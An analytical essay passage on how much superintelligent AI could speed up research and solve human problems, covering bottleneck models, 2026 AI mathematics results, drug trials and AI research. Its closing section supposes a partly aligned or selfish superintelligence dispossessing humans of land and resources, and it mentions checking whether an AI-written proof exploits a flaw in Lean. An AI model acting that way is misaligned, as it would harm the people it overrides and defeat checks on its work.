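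But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, perfecting it removes a sixth of the total instead of a third, and progress speeds up by a factor of (6/5)² = 1.44. Over 150 years, even this speedup would make a large difference. Living standards would rise about fifteenfold at 1.8% a year, roughly the long-run growth rate of productivity in the United States, and about fiftyfold at 2.6%, which is about 1.44 times as fast.

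AI can do much more if it also takes over work that people do now. Suppose people keep a fraction ρ of their present tasks and machines become infinitely productive at everything else. The total in the brackets falls to 2ρ/3 of its old value, so progress speeds up by a factor of

(3/(2ρ))² = 2.25/ρ².

If AI takes over 25% of human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and the limit is 4. If it takes over 90%, ρ is 0.1 and the limit is 225. The last few human tasks make an enormous difference because, once the other tasks take no time or money, the laboratory spends all its time and money on the ones that remain.

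To speed up progress tenfold, ρ has to fall to about 0.47, so AI must take over slightly more than half of the human tasks. If people keep a larger share, progress stays below ten times its old rate, however intelligent AI is at the other tasks and even if the laboratory spends its whole budget on the human ones. Beyond the halfway point, automating more tasks quickly reduces how productive the machines need to be. If AI takes over 60% of human tasks, machines must become about 100 times as productive to reach the tenfold target, but at 80% they need only about a 10-fold increase.

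Machines would speed up progress less if they took over more tasks without getting better at them. Jones considers a field in which machines do half of the tasks for a third of the money, which implies that they are on average four times as cost-effective as people. If machines took over all the remaining tasks with the same advantage, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25.

The figure of 225 also depends on the assumption that telescopes and centrifuges become infinitely productive along with AI. If half of the existing machine tasks stay as they are, Jones's formula gives about 18 instead. Automating every human task would then raise the limit only to 36.

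These limits apply to progress per dollar. In the model, doubling the budget doubles the rate of progress, and governments and companies might well spend more if each research dollar achieved four times as much. But Jones calculates the initial speedup, before the new discoveries have changed anything. In many fields, progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so a fourfold speedup might shrink over the following decades.

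Amodei's forecast for biology is also a tenfold speed-up. In Jones's model with θ = −1, it can come true only if AI takes over about half of what human biologists do. Amodei expects AI to take over more than that. He describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, invents new methods, and either controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students. AI takes over the bench work only if robots do it, because a task that people do on the AI's instructions is still a human task and goes no faster than they can work.

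### How strong the bottlenecks are

All these results depend on θ. The table gives the largest possible speed-up for three values of θ, again assuming that machines take a third of the budget and become infinitely productive. For any θ below zero, the exponent 2 in the formula above becomes (θ − 1)/θ.

| What AI takes over | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine tasks only | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
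| These and 25% of human tasks | 2.8 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| These and 50% of human tasks | 5.2 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| These and 90% of human tasks | 58 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |
| Share of human tasks needed for a tenfold gain | 68% | 53% | 30% |

The limit grows without bound as θ approaches zero, so a claim of a strict speed limit requires good evidence that θ is well below zero.

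Jones takes the value −1 from his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted a formula of the same form to each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and estimated θ from differences in the people who did the research. They found θ below zero in every field and close to −1 in the typical one.

This is good evidence that a strong colleague cannot fully make up for a weak one. It is less direct evidence about tasks and machines, because Ahmadpoor and Jones compared people, not equipment. Jones thinks the same principles apply, but a poor co-author might damage a paper in ways that a slow instrument would not. The study also covers only the range of human ability. When one step comes to need almost no effort, researchers may reorganise their work around it, and nobody can observe how much they would reorganise if a step needed no effort and was done perfectly.

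Jones has other reasons for choosing a low value. In much of research and engineering, a mistake in one part ruins the whole, which implies that θ is zero or less. Several machines have also become almost infinitely better than people at an important task without speeding up the wider work to match. A computer can run a statistical regression on a million observations in seconds, while an economist working by hand would need a lifetime, but economists' understanding of the economy has not grown thousands of times faster. In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones applied the same argument to the whole economy. Over about 50 years, the number of calculations a dollar buys grew by a factor of roughly 10¹⁷, while productivity only tripled. This is partly because people spend so much on things that computers barely improved, such as restaurant meals and construction.

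These examples make a θ near 1 very hard to believe. They don't distinguish well between −0.5 and −2, partly because there is no agreed measure of how fast economics or astronomy progresses, as Jones admits about his own field. They also involve machines that could do only one kind of task. A telescope cannot interpret its observations or propose the next one, but an AI system may be able to do both. Jones's model allows for this, and it is why he considers the share of tasks that AI can take over more important than how good it is at any of them.

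Researchers could measure that share. Jones points to PaperBench, a test that breaks replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately marked tasks. In 2025 the best AI system managed 21% of them. Later systems are far more capable, but the method would still show which tasks remain with people. The share will differ greatly between fields. Reasoning makes up nearly all the work in pure mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest, but drug development also involves a lot of experimenting.

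Bottlenecks can also occur at a higher level. A person's health depends on many organs, and somebody whose cancer is cured may soon die of heart disease or dementia. To extend lives greatly, researchers would need rapid progress against most major diseases at once, and the slowest of these efforts would limit the gains most. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

### Why the returns might saturate

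In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, AI researcher Kording and economist Marinescu (2025) built a similar model for the whole economy, not just research, and divided it into two sectors. The intelligence sector includes everything people can do without a body or at a distance. This may be a large part of all work, since about 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. The physical sector includes everything else, including surgery and classroom teaching, which demand a lot of thought but require somebody to be in the room.

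Each sector uses human labour and its own kind of capital, and the economy combines the two sectors' outputs much as Jones's laboratory combines its tasks. Kording and Marinescu assume that these outputs are complements, so more of one cannot easily replace the other. Cooking, for example, needs a recipe and a cook. A better recipe improves the meal up to a point, but Kording and Marinescu know of none that makes people enjoy food dramatically more. Similarly, a smarter controller lets a car factory produce more and waste less, until the machines are running as fast as they safely can.

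If the physical sector stays the same size, extra intelligence adds less and less, and total output approaches a ceiling. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. With equal weights and harmonic averaging, for instance, unlimited intelligence would at most double output. If intelligence could substitute for the physical sector, output could keep growing without a ceiling through AI alone. They suggest that differing assumptions about whether the two are substitutes explain much of the disagreement between economists, who mostly expect a mild effect, and AI experts who expect explosive growth.

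They also simulate wages, which matter for poverty. As AI takes over intelligence work, people move into physical work. In the main simulation, wages first rise because the economy produces more, then fall because too many people are competing for the remaining jobs. But if AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the period of automation and then level off.

Kording and Marinescu's evidence for saturation varies in quality. They cite findings that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that among the very highest earners cognitive ability falls slightly as income rises. But these findings compare humans, whose abilities differ far less from one another than they would from a superintelligence's, and high earnings reflect luck and connections as well as useful work. The modest growth that followed the spread of cheap computers is more relevant.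 Kording and Marinescu base the degree of substitution between the sectors on an estimate of how easily manufacturers substitute machines for workers. That is a reasonable starting point, but replacing a worker with a machine is different from replacing a laboratory with a simulation.

The ceiling also holds only if physical production stays fixed. An economy that used its new intelligence to build more factories and robots would raise it. Kording and Marinescu reply that robots improve much more slowly than software. In their model, the supply of physical equipment therefore determines how fast the economy grows once intelligence is abundant.

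### Ways round the bottlenecks

The most serious reply to both models is that a superintelligence would change how research is done. Amodei argues that in the short run a system has to wait for slow experiments like everyone else, but in the long run it may invent a method that makes a slow experiment unnecessary, for example by learning from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals.

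Jones's limits apply to a fixed list of tasks, and this kind of invention changes the list. A good simulation replaces an animal experiment with a computation. A robot takes over bench work from a person, which lowers ρ. Choosing experiments better reduces the number needed. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would make the two sectors easier to substitute for each other. So the models can show how much intelligence adds to research as people do it today, but not how fast intelligence would change the way people do it.

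Simulation offers the largest savings in time, but a simulation has to be accurate, and checking its accuracy requires real-world data. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. Nobody has a comparable record of how whole human bodies respond to thousands of drugs. A simulator that had proved accurate for familiar drugs could also fail for one that worked in a new way, so doctors would still want to test that drug on patients. Even if one step could be predicted perfectly, the other steps would still take time. Jones notes that AlphaFold has not by itself made drug design much faster, because knowing a protein's shape is an early step in a long process.

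Robots let a laboratory run many more experiments at once and work through the night, though they don't make cells grow faster. Robots help most when the experiments are independent. If a researcher wants to test 10,000 molecules on the same kind of cell, enough robots can test them all in the time it takes to test one. Adding more robots doesn't help if each test depends on the result of the last.

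Clinical trials are usually the longest wait, and Amodei makes a good case that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients. Regulators are also quicker to approve it. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He thinks medicine could still be transformed within 5 to 10 years if a drug took about a year from start to finish and needed only a few attempts, and if researchers could develop many drugs at once.

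Researchers in the COVID-19 vaccine trials could see the difference between the vaccine and the placebo within months because the disease was spreading so widely that enough volunteers caught it. Most trials lack this advantage. A drug's large benefit also doesn't make its rare harms easier to detect. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, researchers must give it to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing one such death. Regulators could approve a very effective drug before they knew whether it had such rare harms, and for a fatal disease they probably should, but they would be accepting a risk that intelligence alone had not removed.

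Ageing is the hardest case because the most direct way to test an anti-ageing drug is to wait and see how long people live. Two consecutive five-year trials would take up Amodei's whole decade. His solution is to find biomarkers, measurements such as blood tests that quickly show whether a person is ageing more slowly. But a drug might improve the measurement without slowing ageing, and researchers would have to follow patients for many years to rule this out completely. Amodei concedes that even if scientists had doubled the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, they might not know it yet. This uncertainty affects Bostrom's calculation, in which most of the benefit of an early launch came from ending ageing.

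### Problems of coordination and value

Some problems persist even though people already know what would solve them. Climate change is partly like this. Suppose that each of ten countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 3, and that each cut brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and pays 3, for a net gain of 7. But a country that refuses while the other nine cut gains 9 and pays nothing. Each country does best by not cutting, as a more intelligent analyst would also conclude, and if they all act on this reasoning, none of them cuts.

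In *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), Tanya de Villiers-Botha doubts that a superintelligence would solve problems such as poverty, hunger and climate change. These problems seem intractable partly because solving them requires many parties who habitually pursue their own short-term interests to act differently. A solution would have to be effective, morally acceptable to everyone, and possible within the available time and resources. De Villiers-Botha thinks such solutions may not exist, and that if they do, even a very intelligent system would find them extremely hard to achieve.

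The chapter also doubts that anyone will soon build a system that could try. It draws on research up to 2024, and some of its doubts about what AI can do are out of date given results since then. The argument about coordination doesn't depend on those doubts, because it would apply to a system of any ability.

Requiring a solution to be morally acceptable to everyone is too strict, though. Few successful policies have met that test, and health workers eradicated smallpox without unanimous consent. Technology can also change the problem itself. In the example of the ten countries, suppose a superintelligence invents an energy source that lowers the cost of cutting emissions from 3 to 0.5. Each country now gains 1 from its own cut and pays only 0.5, so it cuts emissions whatever the others do, and they no longer need a treaty. Amodei hopes for something like this when he says AI-enhanced research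 could make climate action so much cheaper that objections to it become moot. De Villiers-Botha allows that a cheap and easy solution might turn up, but sees a significant chance that it won't.

De Villiers-Botha argues against expanding AI quickly, despite its energy use, in the hope that a superintelligence will repair the climate. The emissions from data centres are certain and begin at once, while the remedy might come too late or never. This objection is weaker if AI needs little energy or if developers can power it without fossil fuels.

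Poverty is partly a problem of coordination and partly of knowledge. Amodei is less confident that AI can speed up progress on poverty than on biology, because of corruption, weak institutions and the complexity of economies. Economists have long argued over whether a central planner could gather the scattered knowledge that markets use to set prices. Amodei doubts that even AI could, although the economist Erik Brynjolfsson pointed out to him that companies such as Walmart and Uber now centrally hold a great deal of knowledge about their customers. Amodei places more hope in good decisions about a few important policies, like those that helped several East Asian economies grow by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, which would raise an average income of $2,000, roughly that of sub-Saharan Africa, to more than $12,000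 in ten years.

Inventions can reduce the amount of cooperation that health campaigns need. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment every time they catch it. With a one-time vaccine, health workers would have to reach each person only once, and a genetic change that spread through wild mosquitoes might require no contact with patients. But releasing altered mosquitoes would raise a problem of consent, because it would affect everyone in a region, including people who objected. Amodei still guesses that only about half of the health benefits of AI would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

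Greater intelligence may bring no overall gain in a conflict, because both sides can use it. If one government uses AI to write propaganda and another uses it to expose propaganda, both may work much harder without either getting ahead. Amodei therefore sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance peace or democracy in the way he expects it to advance health.

Greater intelligence may not settle disagreements about values. Suppose a country can afford either a treatment that gives its oldest citizens five more years or better schools for its poorest children. A superintelligence could work out what each choice would cost and whom it would help, and it might find a way to make both cheaper. But if the country still had to choose, its citizens could accept all of these findings and still disagree about how much an old person's extra years should count against a child's education.

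## Which hard problems has AI solved quickly so far, and which has it not?

AI has advanced fastest in fields where nearly all the work is thinking and a computer can check the answer. Mathematics is the clearest example. Drug development is at the other extreme, because somebody has to grow the cells and treat the patients, and it can take ten years to learn whether a drug works. Software and design work fall in between, because they need no laboratory but often only the customer can judge whether the result is good.

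### A wave of solved problems in mathematics

In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939. Mathematicians had verified the answer by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). On September 8 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for a flowing fluid can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. On October 6 the company released results on 372 open problems.

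Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the figures for the October release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 problems in the release, the model fully solved 63% and settled special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems it tried. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI paid between about $1,700 and $17,000 for each complete solution. Even the higher figure is only a few months of a mathematician's salary. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

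Some of the solutions combined ideas that people already had. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that OpenAI's model used a favourite trick of his to solve two problems that he thought could hardly be less related. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. This supports Amodei's view that some discoveries need somebody who has read everything and can make the right connection.

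*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annual rate is about 16 times that record.

Ranking problems by mentions favours famous ones, which are not always the most useful. But many able people have already failed to solve the famous problems, so AI has clearly done more than solve neglected ones. It also has not relied mainly on counterexamples, where a single lucky find can settle a question. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the results that people produced over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's release.

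### One proof from search to check

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers thin out. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. Below ten billion there are 455,052,511 primes, and the estimate is too high by only 3,104. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for ten billion is 100,000. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains the original form of the hypothesis, which says that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line in the complex plane.

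On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had Claude begin in a simpler setting and then moved the work to another, where he thought he could combine two ideas. He says one of Claude's later suggestions was crucial. The work took months of expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The case therefore shows how fast an expert and an AI can work together on a very hard problem, but not how long the AI would have needed alone.

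Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code rather than a paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions that people should ask about any proof that AI has written in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

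1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not some easier one?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean itself?

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers answered all four within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, because it belongs to Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement in Mathlib, in case a changed definition had made the theorem trivial. The volunteers then ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

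Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check of the proof. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results those theorems depend on.

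A proof in ordinary language takes much longer to check. On the same day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

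Lean checks only what is in the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof, so the Lean check is no evidence that the written argument works. Alpöge's proof did not have this problem because it had no written version.

### Checking old proofs and finding lost numbers

AI has also checked work that people finished long ago. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the whole proof in Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code.

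The translation exposed mistakes in the published articles. Most were small, such as misprints and errors in tables, but 34 were serious enough for Axiom to call them noteworthy. The worst concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves the theorem by a different route. AI found mistakes that specialists had missed while relying on the classification for decades, though it had their articles to start from.

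Solutions to some puzzles outside pure mathematics are just as easy to check. Widely used American encryption standards depend on elliptic curves generated from "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 without explaining them, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. An employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, but human searchers did not find it.

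An internal Claude model found the real source of the seeds for the ECDSA curves in under half an hour, as Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, which makes a deliberate weakness in the curves much less plausible. Starting the same generator at the same clock setting produces the same numbers, so a correct answer is unmistakable. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

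### Whether solving a problem is the same as understanding it

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies harm the subject by using famous problems as a benchmark. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want.

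Tao (2026), one of the signatories, had given the Navier–Stokes problem as an example eight days earlier. Solving it would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers and meteorologists already know from experience how well their methods work. Much of a solution's value would lie in the ideas people developed on the way. Tao feared that if AI produced most of the solution, the answer might arrive in a form that spoiled the problem as a source of further advances.

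The objection is particularly strong for mathematics because people can't set the same problem again once it has been solved. By contrast, as djbinder points out, professional Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether AI is "solving" mathematics as many say it solved chess and Go.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He still expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as a further reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to let AI do the understanding and applying too. He agrees with the medallists that human understanding matters most, but he doesn't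 think an early solution destroys it.

Events since then give him some support. When three results appeared on November 20, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed them by how well people had "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, came first. Alpöge and two colleagues had written it with heavy help from AI, in a form people can read. The Riemann proof came last, but five days later Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein has also used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to the proof, though the guide still assumes 13 statements without proving them.

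For many of humanity's problems, the result matters more than the explanation. Doctors relieved pain with aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Similarly, a patient would lose little if AI found a cure before biologists understood it, provided that trials had shown it to be safe. But without an explanation, biologists would have less idea how to treat the next disease.

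### Experimental science

OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that biologists usually give to specialised models. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports laboratory evidence that the proteins bound to their targets, of which there were five. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News (2026), summarising a report in the journal *Nature*, says about 11% of the designs bound.

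A low success rate matters little when a laboratory can easily test many designs. If each protein design has an independent 11% chance of binding to its target, a laboratory that makes 20 of them has a 90% chance of getting at least one that binds. But binding in a dish is only an early requirement for a medicine. The protein must also reach the right tissue, do something useful there and not harm the patient, and researchers can't test 20 candidates on patients as easily as in a dish.

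The drug rentosertib shows how long the later steps take. In about 18 months, Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein involved in a disease that scars the lungs and design a molecule to block that protein. People first took the drug at the end of 2021. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, by Xu and colleagues, reported the results of a trial in 71 patients in the middle of 2025. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day for 12 weeks could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average than before, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the results were only enough to justify a larger trial.

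*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) looked at AI-discovered drugs that had completed a phase of testing by the end of 2023. Between 80% and 90% passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug helps patients, and this is close to the usual rate. Few drugs were counted, especially in the second phase. Still, the pattern makes sense if AI had become good at designing molecules that behave well in the body but was little better than human researchers at working out what causes a disease.

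Even if AI made drug design much faster, most of the wait for a new drug would remain. The trade group BIO found in 2021 that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from first human trial to approval. If the work before the trials takes five years and AI eliminates it, the total falls from 15.5 years to 10.5, which is only about 1.5 times as fast. Better-chosen drugs could shorten the trials too, as Amodei hopes, but rentosertib's trials took longer than designing it did.

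In September 2026 Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, published *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, those surveyed said it saves them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that means doing 40 hours' work in about 33, or working about 1.2 times as fast.

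About 41% of them said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. Under Jones's model of research, we would expect the backlog to grow when AI speeds up thinking more than testing. Codreanu and colleagues likewise conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Having more ideas still helps scientists, because they can test the best ones first, but a growing backlog means that extra ideas are no longer what these laboratories need most.

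### Paid work and AI research

Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent in the original study met this standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 16 times the best original score, 13 months later. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

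This is very fast progress in a field without automatic checking, so such checking helps AI improve but isn't required. Still, a client who hired the best agent would get substandard work on nearly six projects in ten, and would have to check every project to find out which. The index covers only work that people can do through a computer, so it doesn't show how fast AI would improve at nursing or construction.

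AI research matters most for the future pace of progress, because Good's intelligence explosion would have to start there, but the evidence on it conflicts. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment.

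The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both accounts can be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help might be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise slow down. Kavukcuoglu was also describing more recent work, and the head of a company has reasons to make its methods sound powerful.

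Figures from OpenAI suggest a real acceleration. In November the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, would have suggested a slowdown.

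Something at OpenAI clearly changed, but we can't tell from the loss how much of the change came from AI rather than from human researchers or better use of computers. A sevenfold change in this measure also doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast. To isolate AI's contribution, a company would have to compare similar research projects done with and without AI.

### How far the speed carries over

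Yudkowsky thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has consequences well beyond mathematics. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He also notes that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in about 2035.

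The way developers train models gives some support to this argument. Developers can have a model attempt a problem repeatedly and reward whatever led to a correct answer. They can do this millions of times when a computer checks the answers. A drug trial gives one answer after several years, by which time the developer will have replaced the model that designed the drug. Quick checks therefore shorten each project and also make the next model better at such projects.

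It therefore matters a great deal which problems have a definite test. A new AI training method has one, because a computer can calculate the loss it achieves, although a large training run may take months and be very expensive. A cure for cancer also has one in principle, since patients either recover or don't, but the test is slow and puts people at risk. The two sides in a territorial dispute may not accept any common test of whether a division is fair.

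None of the systems behind these results is a superintelligence. The best are superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, as djbinder writes, but the leading agent still fails at most freelance projects. We also can't infer from AI's record so far how many years a superintelligence would save by finding ways around slow experiments, because no system can yet predict a new drug's effects in patients well enough for doctors to skip the trial.

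## Would a far more capable agent gain anything by helping weaker ones?

An aligned superintelligence would help people because it wanted to. But developers might only partly succeed in aligning it, and they might not be able to tell whether they had succeeded. People would be safer if it also had a selfish reason to help them, as a baker who dislikes his customers still has a reason to sell them bread. The baker and his customers are roughly equal in ability, though, and an agent far more capable than people may not have such a reason.

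### Hume's weaker species

In 1751 the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a rational species living among humans but too weak in body and mind to ever make them suffer for mistreating it. He concluded that common humanity would oblige people to treat such creatures gently, but people would owe them no justice. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and links it to the idea that justice depends on a rough equality of power.

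Hume used "justice" to mean mainly the rules about property and promises. He thought people keep these rules because they benefit from them. A farmer who steals his neighbour's grain may lose his own grain in return, or find that nobody will help with his harvest. If he could steal without these risks, a rule against stealing would be no use to him. He might still leave his neighbour some grain out of kindness, but the neighbour could not insist on it.

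If people lived alongside a superintelligence, they would be the weaker species, and would keep their land, power stations and savings only for as long as it let them. If it came to care slightly less about people, or found a use for their land that it cared about more, it would have no selfish reason to let people keep what they have. Hume's creatures can resent their inferior status, as *Hume on Resentment* points out, but their resentment does their masters no harm.

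Many people reject Hume's view of justice because it seems to imply that nobody owes justice to a baby. An AI that also rejected it might keep its promises to people even when it could safely break them, but such an AI would already be at least partly aligned. A purely selfish AI would treat people well only if it would lose something by treating them badly, most obviously whatever they produce.

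### Why the stronger side may still trade

The economist David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The gains depend on comparative advantage, which means being able to produce something while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 programs or repair 10 pipes, while a person can write one program or repair one pipe. The AI is better at both jobs. But each pipe repair takes the AI six minutes, in which it could have written ten programs, while a person who repairs a pipe gives up only one program. Both therefore gain if the AI gives the person between one and ten programs for each repair.

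Say the AI trades five programs for each pipe repair. A person working alone for ten hours might write five programs and repair five pipes. If the person instead repairs ten pipes and trades five of those repairs to the AI, they end up with five repaired pipes and 25 programs. The AI needs 15 minutes to write those programs, whereas repairing the five pipes itself would have taken 30 minutes. It can use the 15 minutes it saves to write another 25 programs.

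Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, rely on this effect in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They expect that AI will eventually do every valuable job more efficiently than people, but they think people could still sell their work to AI after that, perhaps for a long time.

However, the AI's gain becomes trivial as it improves. If it becomes ten times as fast at both jobs, it will still trade up to ten programs for a repair, but the deal now saves it only 90 seconds. If it has to spend two minutes explaining which pipes to repair and then checking the work, it does better to repair them itself.

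### Ants and horses

People sometimes doubt that an AI would trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that this has little to do with how weak ants are. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or carrying glue into cracks. She estimates that a million of them could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour. People can't get this work by force, because all they can take from ants is crumbs and dirt.

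Grace thinks the main obstacle to trading with ants is communication. Nobody can tell ants what to do or promise them payment, and an ant may not remember a bargain for five minutes. An AI could talk to people, so it would not face this obstacle. She also doubts that people would need to understand all of the AI's ideas, since a trade can be very simple.

This is a good answer to the claim that a large difference in power rules out trade. But ants would be worth hiring because they can do things that people can't. Grace concedes that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, although she expects people to keep some niche uses for a while.

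One of her examples is less comforting. If people could tell ants to leave the house or die, both sides would be better off than with extermination, since the ants would live and people would avoid the trouble of killing them, but the ants would still lose their home. A superintelligence could offer people the same kind of bargain by telling them to leave a continent.

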